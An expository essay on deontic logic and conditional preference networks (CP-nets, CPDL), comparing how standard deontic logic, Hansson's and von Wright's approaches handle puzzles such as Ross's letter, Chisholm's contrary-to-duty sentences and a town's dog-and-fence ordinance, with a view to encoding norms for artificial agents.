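# Deontic logic and CP-nets: encoding obligations and permissions for artificial agents

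## Norms, deontic logic and CP-nets: the basic concepts

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission, prohibition and related notions. It is used to work out which statements about duties follow from others. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern form in 1951. A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a compact record of preferences of the form "if A, then B rather than C, all else being equal". Artificial intelligence researchers devised CP-nets in the late 1990s. Since 2020 a small group of computer scientists, logicians and legal scholars, most of them in Italy and France, has used them to represent norms. In this literature, a norm is a statement that something is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, possibly under a condition.

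Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor (2022) argue in *Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic* that artificial agents are now so widespread and fast that people can hardly monitor them closely enough to prevent illegal or unethical acts. They suggest building some of the governing into the agents, which requires expressing legal and ethical demands in a form that a program can compute with. In *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets*, Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues (2022) aim to use such representations to assess an agent's behaviour in different situations, detect violations and ensure compliance. A logic cannot ensure compliance by itself, since an agent able to derive its duties may still disregard them. But even assessing behaviour and detecting violations depend on the formal language yielding the right conclusions from a given set of norms, and the best-known candidate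 yields several that almost nobody accepts.

### Standard deontic logic

A situation can be described with a few yes-or-no variables, such as whether a property has a dog and whether it has a fence. A world assigns true or false to every variable, so two variables give four worlds and five give 32. A literal is a variable or its negation. The usual symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" (one or both), and → for the "if … then" of elementary logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second is false.

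Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds an operator O, for "it is obligatory that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes SDL as the most cited and most studied system in the field, and interprets it using possible worlds. Each world has one or more ideal worlds, in which everything obligatory at that world holds. Op is true at a world if p holds in all of its ideal worlds, and Pp, "it is permitted that p", is true if p holds in at least one. If p holds in none, it is forbidden. Permission can therefore be defined in terms of obligation, since Pp is equivalent to ¬O¬p. The actual world need not be one of its own ideal worlds, so the logic allows obligations to be broken.

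Three principles, added to ordinary propositional logic, generate the whole system:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If "p only with q" is obligatory and p is obligatory, so is q.
- D: Op → Pp. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so p and ¬p are never both obligatory.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of the logic, so is Op.

K holds because q is true in any ideal world where both p → q and p are true. D holds because SDL assumes at least one ideal world for every world. Without that assumption, a world might have no ideal worlds, and every proposition would then be vacuously true in all of them and hence obligatory. Necessitation oddly makes it obligatory that it either rains or does not rain. Few logicians defend the rule on its merits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy; they keep it because it places SDL in a well-understood family of modal logics.

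SDL also results from ranking all the worlds from worst to best, with at least one at the top, and counting p as obligatory when p holds in all the best worlds. The order of the worlds below the top does not affect what is obligatory, and this causes much of the trouble with SDL.

### Three puzzles

The first puzzle comes from the legal theorist Alf Ross. Let p stand for "you post the letter" and b for "you burn it". Since p → (p ∨ b) is a truth of logic, necessitation gives O(p → (p ∨ b)), and K then gives Op → O(p ∨ b). So the duty to post the letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. SDL does not make burning acceptable, because if you cannot both post the letter and burn it, no ideal world contains a burned letter. But the derived duty is still strange, because burning the letter fulfils it. A program that went through its derived duties one at a time and fulfilled each in the easiest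 way might well burn the letter.

The derivation is an instance of a general rule. Whenever p logically implies q, Op implies Oq.

The second puzzle concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because someone has violated another obligation. They are common in ordinary life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the examples of apologising to a friend you have hurt and paying a fine on overdue books, and explains their importance by the plain fact that most people neglect their duties now and then and should make the best of it when they do. In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm put together four sentences of this kind:

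1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences are consistent in English, and none of them follows from the others. A good formalisation should preserve both features. If g stands for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the natural translation is Og, O(g → t), ¬g → O¬t and ¬g. The first two formulas imply Ot by K, and the last two imply O¬t by ordinary logic. Logicians call the first step deontic detachment and the second factual detachment. Together they violate D, since Jones then both ought to tell them and ought not to.

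Rewriting one of the sentences can remove the contradiction, but then the sentences are no longer independent. If the third becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it is equivalent to O(g ∨ ¬t), which follows from Og by the same step that took Ross from posting to posting-or-burning. Og also implies O(¬g → t), the duty to tell if he stays at home, so the third sentence no longer guides what he should do in that case. If the second sentence instead becomes g → Ot, it follows from ¬g, because an "if … then" with a false first part is automatically true. Giving up D doesn't help either. The clash between Ot and O¬t remains, and in SDL without D one such clash makes every proposition obligatory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, which leaves an agent with no guidance.

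James Forrester's gentle murderer paradox, published in 1984, needs fewer premises than Chisholm's: you ought not to kill; if you kill, you ought to kill gently; and you do kill. Let k stand for killing and h for killing gently. From k and k → Oh we get Oh. But nobody can kill gently without killing, so h implies k, and the general rule takes us from Oh to Ok. You therefore ought to kill, which conflicts with the first premise. This case is harsher than Chisholm's because you can obey the secondary duty to kill gently only by breaking the primary one, whereas Jones can stay silent whether or not he goes. Here too, putting the whole conditional under the operator, as O(k → h), fails to capture the secondary duty, because that formula follows from O¬k alone, as does the duty to kill brutally if you kill.

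Logicians have proposed many solutions, some of which revise the logic and some the translation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nearly everyone agrees that no combination of the one-place operator O with → captures what Chisholm's third sentence means. Conditional obligation needs a two-place operator. O(q | p) stands for "given p, q is obligatory", and P(q | p) for "given p, q is permitted", while plain Oq is the case where the condition is trivially true. (Loreggia and his co-authors write the condition first, so their O(p | q) is the same norm as O(q | p) here.) The notation does not specify when O(q | p) is true, which requires a theory of conditional duty.

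### Dogs, fences, cats and bobcats

To test their own answer, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, took an example about beach houses from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot and moved it to an imaginary town of cat lovers. The mayor, Mary, enacts these norms:

1. There must be no dog: O(¬d).
2. If there is a dog, there must be a fence: O(f | d).
3. If there is no dog, there must be no fence: O(¬f | ¬d).
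4. Residents may have a cat or not, as they like: L(c).
5. If there is a fence, it must be white: O(w | f).

L(c) abbreviates P(c) ∧ P(¬c), which means that it is permitted to have a cat and also permitted not to have one. Such a two-sided permission is called a liberty. No norm mentions bobcats.

The second norm is contrary-to-duty because it applies only to people who have broken the first. It is the only norm that the 2022 version classes this way. The 2020 paper also included the fifth, on the grounds that having a fence already breaks a rule, but that is true only of houses without a dog.

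Leave out the cats and the paint, and four worlds remain.

| World | Norms violated |
|---|---|
| no dog, no fence | none |
| no dog, fence | O(¬f \| ¬d) |
| dog, fence | O(¬d) |
| dog, no fence | O(¬d) and O(f \| d) |

SDL classes the first world as ideal and the other three as non-ideal. The ideal world has no fence, so "no fence" is unconditionally obligatory. A household that has a dog and will keep it must choose between the last two rows, neither of which is ideal. If it follows SDL's only duty about fences, it puts up no fence and ends up in the only row with two violations.

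SDL allows different worlds to have different ideal worlds, but making fences ideal for houses with dogs conflicts with Mary's norms. Dogs are still forbidden there, so a dog owner's ideal worlds would have to contain a fence and no dog, which her third norm rules out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same effect, usually called the pragmatic oddity, in a case about promises, where the logic makes it obligatory both to keep the promise and to apologise for breaking it.

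Mary's norms intuitively rank a dog with a fence above a dog without one, and both below no dog and no fence. Representing this ranking takes at least three levels, but SDL has only two. Loreggia and colleagues conclude that the semantics must distinguish degrees of preferability among imperfect worlds. This leaves open how to order those worlds. Counting violations, for instance, would rank the second and third rows equally, while comparing them directly favours the one without the dog, since they differ only in that respect. Commercial contracts also need such an order, because they contain many clauses about what a party must do after it has failed to perform, such as notifying the other side, replacing defective goods or paying a penalty.

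The cats and the bobcats raise a separate difficulty, which is that "permitted" has two senses. An act is strongly permitted if an explicit norm permits it, and weakly permitted if no norm forbids it. In Mary's town, keeping a cat is strongly permitted, but keeping a bobcat is only weakly permitted. A resident called John keeps a bobcat in his garden and thinks he may, since nothing prohibits it, while Mary thinks he should have asked first. They could both be right. Legal theorists were arguing about this difference before deontic logic existed, because it bears on whether a legal system can have gaps.

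The difference disappears in SDL, where permission is just the absence of a prohibition. Every proposition is obligatory, forbidden or optional, with no fourth category for matters that nobody has considered, so if bobcats are neither forbidden nor compulsory, they have the same status as cats. Legal logic usually restores the difference by looking at what the norms entail: an act is strongly permitted when they entail its permission, and weakly permitted when they fail to entail its prohibition. Calegari and colleagues instead locate the difference in the ranking of worlds. Two worlds are indifferent if the ranking places them equally high, and incomparable if it does not rank them against each other. A house with a cat and the same house without one are indifferent, while a house with a bobcat and the same house without one are incomparable. I think this describes John's situation only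 up to a point, because it records that the town has no view on bobcats but leaves open whether a resident, or a machine, may act where the town has no view.

### CP-nets

Ranking worlds one by one soon becomes impractical, because each additional variable doubles their number. A CP-net avoids the need to list every world. In the standard example, a diner prefers red wine to white if the main course is meat, and white to red if it is fish, all else being equal. We also assume that the diner prefers meat to fish.

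| Variable | Given | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| main course | (no condition) | meat over fish |
| wine | meat | red over white |
| wine | fish | white over red |

A CP-net consists of a directed graph and a set of tables. The graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y whenever the preference about Y depends on the value of X. X is then called a parent of Y. Here a single arrow runs from the main course to the wine. Each variable has a table that gives the preferred order of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

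The tables order worlds by comparing pairs that differ in only one variable. In each pair, the better world has the value preferred by the row of that variable's table that matches its parents' values. Moving from the worse world to the better is called an improving flip. One world dominates another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. For example, the diner can improve fish with red wine to fish with white, then to meat with white, then to meat with red. These flips rank all four meals in a single line from worst to best. A CP-net is consistent if no world dominates itself, that is, if no chain of improving flips returns to its starting point.

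In the second step of that chain, from fish to meat, meat with white wine ranks above fish with white wine, even though the diner likes white wine with fish but not with meat. This follows from "all else being equal", because an unconditional preference for meat over fish applies whatever the wine. A diner who would rather have fish when only white wine is available needs a different net, with an arrow from the wine to the main course.

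The notation is compact. A variable with two yes-or-no parents has a table of four rows, so twenty yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each need no more than eighty rows to describe an order over more than a million worlds. The resulting order may leave some pairs of worlds unranked. Without the preference for meat over fish, the wine table still ranks the two meat dinners against each other and the two fish dinners against each other, but no chain of improvements connects a meat dinner with a fish dinner.

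In the original definition, every row must rank one value strictly above the other, so it cannot represent Mary's cats or John's bobcat. Later, CP-nets with indifference allowed ties, and generalized CP-nets (GCP-nets) allowed tables with missing or conflicting entries.

Calegari and colleagues assume that a norm imposing an obligation expresses a social preference for situations in which people comply with it over situations in which they do not, and that a liberty expresses indifference between the two alternatives. O(f | d) then means that, given a dog, a fence is better than no fence, all else being equal. This has the same form as the diner's rule about meat and red wine.

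## Deontic logics that rank worlds from worse to better

The idea of explaining duties by ranking worlds is much older than CP-nets. Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, find it in G. E. Moore, who held that calling an act obligatory means that it would leave the world with more good or less evil than any alternative. From the late 1960s, logicians used the idea to repair SDL, replacing the division into ideal and non-ideal worlds with a relation, often called betterness, that holds between two worlds when one is at least as good as the other. Van Benthem and Liu (2010), in *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences*, point out that this relation lets us reason about the lesser of two evils and about improving a bad situation without going straight to the ideal.

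### The best of the remaining worlds

In 1969 the Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed what became the classic definition of conditional obligation. O(q | p) is true when q holds in all the best p-worlds, meaning the worlds where p is true that no other p-world betters. In symbols, best(p) ⊆ ‖q‖, where ‖q‖ is the set of worlds in which q is true. Hansson considered several kinds of ranking, the most orderly of which is a total preorder. It sorts all the worlds into levels from best to worst, with worlds in the same level tied. Unconditional Oq works as in SDL, but conditional obligations can also depend on the lower levels, because a condition can exclude all the worlds at the top.

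A ranking that satisfies Mary's three norms about dogs and fences must put "no dog, no fence" alone at the top, and "dog, fence" above "dog, no fence". The best world has no dog, which gives O(¬d). The best world without a dog has no fence, which gives O(¬f | ¬d). If a household has a dog and will keep it, only the two worlds with a dog remain, and the better one has a fence. This gives O(f | d), the duty that SDL could not express.

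The unconditional duty not to have a fence, O(¬f), still holds, as in SDL, but if there is a dog, the duty is to have one. In general, O(q) does not imply O(q | p) under Hansson's definition, and some critics have objected to this. Van Benthem and colleagues reply that we should expect this from the idea of "best worlds". Mary's norms support their reply, because if the implication held, a dog owner would have to both put up a fence and not put one up.

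Chisholm's four sentences, written as Og, O(t | g), O(¬t | ¬g) and ¬g, are now consistent too. Og means that Jones goes in all the best worlds. These are therefore also the best of the worlds where he goes, so by O(t | g) he tells his neighbours in them, and Ot follows. This inference is called deontic detachment. Factual detachment fails, because ¬g and O(¬t | ¬g) do not imply O¬t. If Jones is not going, he therefore has to ask what he ought to do given ¬g, because his unconditional obligation is still to tell his neighbours he is coming.

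A program that uses this definition needs a rule for choosing which facts to put in the condition, and the definition doesn't include one. If the condition contains everything that is currently true of a house with a dog and no fence, only that world is left. That world is then trivially the best, so having a dog and no fence becomes obligatory. The condition should contain only facts that the agent cannot or will not change. Ross's puzzle also arises here, for the same reason as in SDL.

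The definition also leaves part of the ranking open. Mary's norms require "no dog, fence" to be below the top, but it could be above both dog worlds, between them or below both. If it is below "dog, fence", the best world with a fence has a dog, and O(d | f) is true. A resident with a fence would then have a duty to get a dog, even though the ordinance forbids dogs.

### All else being equal

Georg Henrik von Wright had already described a different way of comparing worlds in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). On his account, someone who prefers p to ¬p prefers a world with p to a world without it whenever the two are alike in every other respect. Worlds that also differ in other ways need not be in any particular order. This is called a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") preference.

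If we read Mary's norms in this way, O(¬d) makes two comparisons, one between the houses with a fence and one between the houses without. "No dog, fence" is better than "dog, fence", and "no dog, no fence" is better than "dog, no fence". The other two norms add that "no dog, no fence" is better than "no dog, fence", and that "dog, fence" is better than "dog, no fence". Together these comparisons put all four worlds in a single line:

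no dog, no fence > no dog, fence > dog, fence > dog, no fence

The duty to get a dog no longer holds, since the best world with a fence has no dog. Nor does plain O(¬f), because it would require a house without a fence to be better even when there is a dog. Von Wright's reading therefore determines more of the order than Hansson's, and the only duties about fences it yields are the ones Mary enacted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* describes ceteris paribus preference as the basis of CP-nets, whose improving flips are comparisons of this kind.

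"Ceteris paribus" is ambiguous, however. Van Benthem, Girard and Roy (2009), in *Everything Else Being Equal*, distinguish "all other things being equal" from "all other things being normal". Suppose a blind resident of Mary's town needs a guide dog. If O(¬d) means that having no dog is better when things are normal, she may be an exception. If it means that having no dog is better when everything else is equal, the norm applies to her too, because the comparison includes worlds where she needs a dog but has none. Mary could then make an exception only by writing it into the norm's condition.

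Their modal logic makes explicit what has to stay equal by using a set of formulas, Γ. Two worlds are comparable only if every formula in Γ has the same truth value in both. The modal operators then describe what is true in at least one, or in all, of the comparable worlds that are at least as good as the present one. If Γ is empty, every world is comparable with every other. If Γ contains all the variables except the one in question, the result is von Wright's comparison. *Everything else being equal* (van Benthem, Roy and Girard, 2007), a version of the same paper, also applies the logic to equilibria in games, which suit it because a player at an equilibrium cannot do better by changing strategy while the other players keep theirs.

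Von Wright came to doubt that preference could explain every notion of value. In *The logic of preference reconsidered* (1972), he considered defining a good state as one preferred to its contradictory, but found that this conflicted with several deep-rooted intuitions. He thought a more satisfying definition would compare states with one that has no value at all. A dog owner's fence illustrates the problem with the first definition, since it is better than no fence but nobody in Mary's town would call it good. This problem matters much less for a theory of duty than for a theory of goodness, because a contrary-to-duty norm often demands the lesser evil.

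### Ranking the norms

The logics so far start with a ranking of worlds and derive duties from it. In *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, van Benthem and colleagues derive the ranking itself from a list of standards, written as formulas, which they call a priority sequence. Each formula implies the next, so the list runs from most to least demanding. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every formula on the list that the other satisfies. A list of n formulas therefore produces at most n + 1 levels.

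For Forrester's gentle murderer, the list is "no murder", followed by "no murder, or a gentle one". Worlds without a murder satisfy both formulas, worlds with a gentle murder satisfy only the second, weaker one, and worlds with a violent murder satisfy neither. Once there has been a murder, no remaining world can satisfy the first formula, so the duty comes from the second, and the murder ought to be gentle. If the murder is violent, the remaining worlds satisfy neither formula, so they are all equally bad and the law gives no further guidance.

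This procedure provably agrees with Hansson's definition. Given p, the obligations are whatever follows from p together with the highest formula on the list that is compatible with p, which is also whatever holds in all the best p-worlds. A lawmaker can add a contrary-to-duty norm in two equivalent ways. Starting from "no murder" alone, she can add "if there is a murder, it is gentle" to the end of the list, or she can move the gentle murders above the violent ones in the existing ranking. *Priority Structures in Deontic Logic* (2014) generalizes this pairing of priorities with Hansson's conditional.

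When each formula implies the next, we get the same order by comparing two worlds on the most important formula that only one of them satisfies. Mary's norms do not form such a chain, since a house without a dog may still break the rule against unnecessary fences. But the paper notes that this requirement could be dropped, and the comparison still works without it. The order then depends on which norm has priority.

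| Priority of the norms | Worlds from best to worst |
|---|---|
| O(¬d), O(f \| d), O(¬f \| ¬d) | no dog, no fence; no dog, fence; dog, fence; dog, no fence |
| O(¬f \| ¬d), O(¬d), O(f \| d) | no dog, no fence; dog, fence; dog, no fence; no dog, fence |

If "no dog" is the most important rule, "no dog, fence" ranks above "dog, fence" because it has no dog. This is the order that von Wright's reading gave. If the most important rule is instead "if no dog, no fence", the house with a fence but no dog falls from second place to last, because it is the only one that breaks that rule. The strange duty to get a dog if you have a fence then returns.

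The six possible orderings of the three norms produce exactly the three strict rankings that Hansson's definition left open. Whenever O(¬d) comes before O(¬f | ¬d), the ranking is the one in the first row. A priority list can therefore determine the ranking, but someone has to supply the priorities because Mary's ordinance contains none.

David Makinson, a logician who argued in 1999 that deontic logic should start from explicit norms, suggested ranking worlds by the norms they violate. This can be done without priorities if one world counts as better than another when it violates only norms that the other also violates, and fewer of them. "No dog, no fence" is then the best world because it violates nothing, and "dog, fence" is better than "dog, no fence". But "no dog, fence" violates a norm that neither dog world violates, so it is incomparable with both. The ranking correctly gives the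 contrary-to-duty obligation to have a fence if there is a dog. But the prohibition on dogs no longer extends to houses with a fence, because "dog, fence" is now one of the two best worlds with a fence.

### Comparing an act with its alternative

Other logicians kept the ranking of worlds but changed the test for an obligation. In 1999, Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan published one such test, which combines Hansson's condition with a stronger one. For O(q | p) to be true, the best p-worlds must be q-worlds, and no p-world without q may be at least as good as any p-world with q. The added condition prevents "dog, fence" from being better than "no dog, fence", which removes the duty to get a dog.

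This comparison does not hold everything else equal. Suppose the town also requires houses to be white. The norm about dogs implies that a white house with a dog is not at least as good as a blue house without one, and the norm about paint implies that the blue house is not at least as good as the white one. Both hold only if the two houses are incomparable, so the logic cannot require a total preorder. A ceteris paribus reading never compares these two houses directly, because they differ in two respects.

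Sven Ove Hansson (not Bengt Hansson) started from preferences between states of affairs and asked how duties should depend on them. Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, discuss his principle of contranegativity, under which q is obligatory if p is obligatory and failing to do q would be worse than failing to do p. For example, if you must return a library book, and leaving a child in danger would be worse than keeping the book, then you must help the child.

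Osherson and Weinstein's own logic gives each world a numerical utility. It represents each proposition by a single world where the proposition is true, chosen from those nearest to the actual world. O(q | p) is true when the world representing p ∧ q has a higher utility than the world representing p ∧ ¬q. In the main version of the logic, the nearest worlds differ from the actual one in no more variables than necessary. The unconditional obligation Of is therefore true when the actual world with a fence has a higher utility than the same world without one. This is von Wright's comparison, but made only from the actual world.

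Under the order from the ceteris paribus reading, Of is true of a house with a dog and O¬f is true of a house without one. Factual detachment therefore holds, unlike in Bengt Hansson's logic, but deontic detachment fails. Osherson and Weinstein give the example of a man who ought to go to church and, if he goes, ought to shout hallelujah. It does not follow that he ought to shout hallelujah, because he may have stayed away, and shouting elsewhere annoys people.

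This seems better suited to an agent that has to act on the facts as they are, but the agent would have to work out its duties again after each step. In a house with a dog and no fence, both O¬d and Of are true. If the agent removes the dog and puts up a fence, it fulfils both duties but ends up with a fence that the town forbids.

Ross's puzzle does not arise in this logic. If you have neither posted nor burned the letter, the nearest worlds in which you post or burn it are one where you only post it and one where you only burn it. Either world may represent "post or burn". If the world where you burn the letter represents it, and burning is worse than doing nothing, you have no duty to post or burn the letter.

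Some plausible inferences also fail. If you ought to tip at one restaurant and ought to tip at another, it seems you ought to tip if you go to either. Osherson and Weinstein can get this result only by weighting the variables so that going to one of the restaurants is a bigger change to the actual world than tipping or going to the other. They also concede that their test ignores relevance. Tying your shoelaces and saving a rainforest is better than tying your shoelaces and not saving it, so by that test tying your shoelaces creates a duty to save the rainforest. They reply that the logic is not meant to explain where duties come from.

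### From preference logic to CP-nets

Computer scientists began to connect duties with conditional preferences well before 2020. In 2001 Cholvy and Garion, two researchers in Toulouse, adapted a logic of conditional preferences by Craig Boutilier, one of the inventors of CP-nets. They did so partly because Boutilier's logic orders worlds by preference, while deontic logic can order them from most to least ideal. Garion's doctoral thesis followed in 2002. In *Exigences, réglementations et contraintes*, a French paper on software and system requirements, Cholvy and Garion rank an agent's requirements by priority and ask which of the most preferred ones are compatible with the regulations and the domain's constraints.

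In their 2001 paper, however, they adopted Boutilier's logic, not the graphs and tables of a CP-net. When Calegari and colleagues wrote their paper in 2020, they knew of several studies that linked norms to ceteris paribus preferences, but none that focused on CP-nets.

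## Obligation as preference with all else equal: the logic CPDL

*A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2020) develops von Wright's comparison into a full deontic logic, called CPDL. It defines an obligation as a strict ceteris paribus preference, so complying is better than not complying when all else is equal. A permission is a weak preference, so the permitted thing is at least as good as its absence. The definitions below come from the journal version (Loreggia et al., 2022), which changed some of the original definitions and added results on computation.

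### Definitions

CPDL starts from a finite list of yes-or-no variables. A model contains every world these variables allow and ranks the worlds from best to worst, possibly with ties. The ranking is a total preorder, like Hansson's, so any two worlds are comparable.

The choice of variables matters because "all else" means all the other variables on the list. Von Wright thought the list need only include what someone takes into account when comparing situations, which he called their "preference horizon". If Mary's list has no variable for blindness, none of her norms can make an exception for guide dogs.

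An obligation to bring about q compares worlds that agree on every variable that does not occur in q. Among these, every world where q is true must be better than every world where q is false. There must also be at least one world where q is true. For permission, "at least as good as" replaces "better than". For a conditional norm, we consider only the worlds where its condition is true.

The notation w > v means that w is better than v, and w ≥ v means that w is at least as good as v. Let w and v be any two worlds that agree on every variable not occurring in q, with q true in w and false in v.

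| Norm | What must be true in some world | What the ranking must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Oq | q | w > v |
| Pq | q | w ≥ v |
| O(q \| p) | p ∧ q | w > v whenever p is true in both |
| P(q \| p) | p ∧ q | w ≥ v whenever p is true in both |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technique of comparing only worlds that agree on whatever is held equal goes back to a 1994 proposal by Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman.

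Mary's norms about dogs and fences produce the same ranking as on von Wright's reading. In that ranking, a fence improves a house with a dog and makes a house without one worse, so none of Of, O¬f, Pf and P¬f is true. In SDL, whatever is not forbidden is permitted, but in CPDL a fence is neither forbidden nor permitted until we know whether there is a dog. Pq is a strong claim because it requires q to be at least as good as ¬q whatever values the other variables take.

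Each norm is true in every world of a model or in none, because its definition refers to the whole ranking, not to the world where we evaluate it. In Osherson and Weinstein's logic, by contrast, the duty to have a fence depends on whether the actual house has a dog. Loreggia and colleagues accept norms that do not vary between worlds because they want to describe a body of norms at a single moment, without modelling how norms change.

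A CPDL model cannot leave John's bobcat unranked, as Calegari and colleagues wanted to do, because all its worlds are comparable. CPDL can still distinguish strong from weak permission by what the norms entail, as legal logic usually does. Mary's norms are true in some models where a bobcat makes a house worse and in others where it makes a house better, so they entail neither a permission nor a prohibition for bobcats.

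### Posting, burning and combining duties

Loreggia and colleagues test the logic on Ross's puzzle with a model of four worlds. As before, p stands for posting the letter and b for burning it. The model has to include a world where you somehow do both, because it leaves out no combination of values. They rank the worlds as follows:

posted only > neither > both > burned only

Op, the obligation to post the letter, requires two comparisons to hold. If you do not burn the letter, posting it must be better than leaving it. If you do burn it, having posted it as well must be better than having only burned it. Both comparisons hold, so posting is obligatory.

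O(p ∨ b) requires more than Op. Both variables occur in the formula, so nothing stays fixed, and each of the three worlds where you post or burn the letter must be better than the world where you do neither. Burning it is worse than doing neither, so you have no duty to post or burn it. SDL's inference from Op to O(p ∨ b) fails in CPDL because the two formulas require different comparisons.

The duty to post or burn the letter can still be true in other models. Suppose the letter contains secrets and an enemy will read it if you leave it on the table. Doing neither may then be the worst of the four worlds. In that case, O(p ∨ b) is true because burning the letter is better than leaving it.

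Two familiar principles still hold. Obligation implies permission, because a world that is better than another is also at least as good. Independent duties also combine. In the model above, Op and O¬b are both true, and together they imply O(p ∧ ¬b), the duty to post the letter without burning it. The proof changes whether one duty is met at a time. Posting and burning the letter is better than only burning it, and only posting it is better than doing both. The better-than relation is transitive, so "posted only" is better than "burned only". It is better than the other two worlds by a single step.

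Loreggia and colleagues prove this for any two duties that share no variables and whose contents are single literals or conjunctions of literals. Disjunctions must be excluded because they can be made true in several ways. Suppose you must lock the door, and must also leave a note or send a message. If messages are much more useful than notes, a locked house with a note may still be worse than an unlocked house with a message. There is then no duty to lock the door and either leave a note or send a message, because some ways of complying are worse than some ways of failing to comply.

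Chisholm's sentences, written as Og, O(t | g), O(¬t | ¬g) and ¬g, are consistent in CPDL. They determine a complete ranking:

goes and tells > goes without telling > stays and says nothing > stays but tells

Neither Ot nor O¬t is true, because telling is better if Jones goes and worse if he stays. CPDL therefore avoids the contradiction by giving up both deontic and ordinary factual detachment. It keeps a stricter form of factual detachment, in which Oq follows from O(q | p) and Up, where Up means that p is true in every world of the model.

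This principle is of limited use because the models contain every combination of values, so Up is true only if p is a tautology. To infer from Jones's staying at home that he should say nothing, we have to remove all the worlds where he goes, which takes us outside the class of models described so far. Og then becomes false, because no remaining world satisfies g. As with Hansson's definition, a program needs a separate rule for deciding which facts to treat as settled.

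### Tautologies and axiom K

Every tautology is obligatory in CPDL. A tautology is true in some world, and no two worlds differ in its truth value, so the comparison is satisfied trivially. The same holds for anything true in every world. If Oq is true, it is true in every world, so Oq has the strange consequence OOq, an obligation that q be obligatory.

In the 2020 version, contradictions were obligatory too, because the definition did not yet require q to be true in some world. Loreggia and colleagues propose excluding tautologies as well, by requiring q to be false in some world. This makes "no tautology is obligatory" a law of the logic, as von Wright wanted, and Oq then implies that OOq is false. They offer this requirement as an optional addition to the main definition.

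Axiom K, by which Op and O(p → q) together imply Oq, fails in CPDL. Loreggia and colleagues take q to be p ∨ b, "you post the letter or burn it". The formula p → (p ∨ b) is a tautology and hence obligatory, and Op is true in the four-world model, but O(p ∨ b) is false in that model.

Every counterexample to K in these models, including this one, depends on a tautology. Suppose that neither p nor p → q is a tautology. Then p is true and q is false in some world, and we can make p false by changing only the variables in p. The new world satisfies p → q, but the old one does not. If Op holds, the old world ranks above the new one, and if O(p → q) holds, the new world ranks above the old one, so the two premises of K contradict each other. If we require that tautologies are not obligatory, K becomes valid again, but only because its premises can never both be true.

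This is more serious than the failure of K itself. It means that Chisholm's second sentence must not be written as O(g → t), because that would contradict Og. Some ordinary regulations also contradict each other in CPDL. Suppose a town requires every house to have a smoke alarm or a sprinkler, and later bans sprinklers to save water. In English the rules are consistent, and together they require an alarm. In CPDL, "an alarm or a sprinkler" requires a house with only a sprinkler to be better than a house with neither, while "no sprinkler" requires it to be worse.

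Writing the first rule as a conditional, "if there is no sprinkler, there must be an alarm", avoids the contradiction. The conditional compares only houses without sprinklers, so it is compatible with the ban. But someone translating a legal code into CPDL would have to know that the two wordings behave differently, even though lawyers might treat them as interchangeable.

### Parts of a duty

In SDL, a duty to do p and q implies a duty to do p. This inference fails in CPDL, and Mary's norms show why it must. A house with no dog and no fence is better than all the others, so O(¬d ∧ ¬f) is true. If this implied O¬f, having no fence would be better even for a house with a dog, which contradicts O(f | d).

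Similarly, a surgeon ought to anaesthetise the patient and operate, but it does not follow that the surgeon ought to operate whether or not the patient is anaesthetised. An agent that treats the two halves of this instruction as separate duties could do great harm if one of them turns out to be impossible.

The disadvantage is that CPDL blocks harmless inferences along with the dangerous ones. Someone told to feed the cat and lock the door would normally conclude that they should lock the door even if they have run out of cat food. In CPDL, this follows only if feeding the cat and locking the door are separate duties. When p and q are different variables, O(p ∧ q) still implies that p is not forbidden, because the world with both is better than the one with q alone.

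### Equivalent formulas and a repair

In CPDL, q can be obligatory while a logically equivalent formula is not. Imagine a neighbouring town that likes fences but dislikes dogs even more:

no dog, fence > no dog, no fence > dog, fence > dog, no fence

A fence is obligatory here, because it improves every house, with or without a dog. The formula (d → f) ∧ f, "if there is a dog there is a fence, and there is a fence", is true in exactly the same worlds as f. But it also contains the variable d, so the presence of a dog is no longer held fixed. For it to be obligatory, every house with a fence would have to be better than every house without one. The second and third worlds in the ranking violate this condition, so the longer formula is not obligatory. O(d → f) is also true in this town, so the example also shows that duties with a variable in common may fail to combine.

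In 2020 Loreggia and colleagues suggested that this result might be a virtue if norms are imperatives, since commanding one thing does not necessarily command everything logically equivalent to it. They are less comfortable with it in the journal version, where they call it acceptable from that point of view but agree that many applications need equivalent formulas to have the same status. Artificial agents seem to be a clear example, because programs constantly rewrite formulas into simpler or more convenient forms, and in CPDL this could create or remove a duty without anyone noticing. The only safe replacements are equivalent formulas that contain exactly the same variables.

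Both versions include a repair that keeps fixed the variables that do not affect whether q is true, instead of those that do not occur in q. A variable has no effect on q if changing its value never changes the truth value of q, whatever values the other variables have. In (d → f) ∧ f, the presence of a dog (d) has no effect, so it stays fixed even though d occurs in the formula. The comparison is then the same as for f, and both formulas are obligatory. *A Novel Approach For a Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2020), a short conference paper, relates this to Nicholas Rescher's idea that "all else being equal" should depend on which statements are independent of each other.

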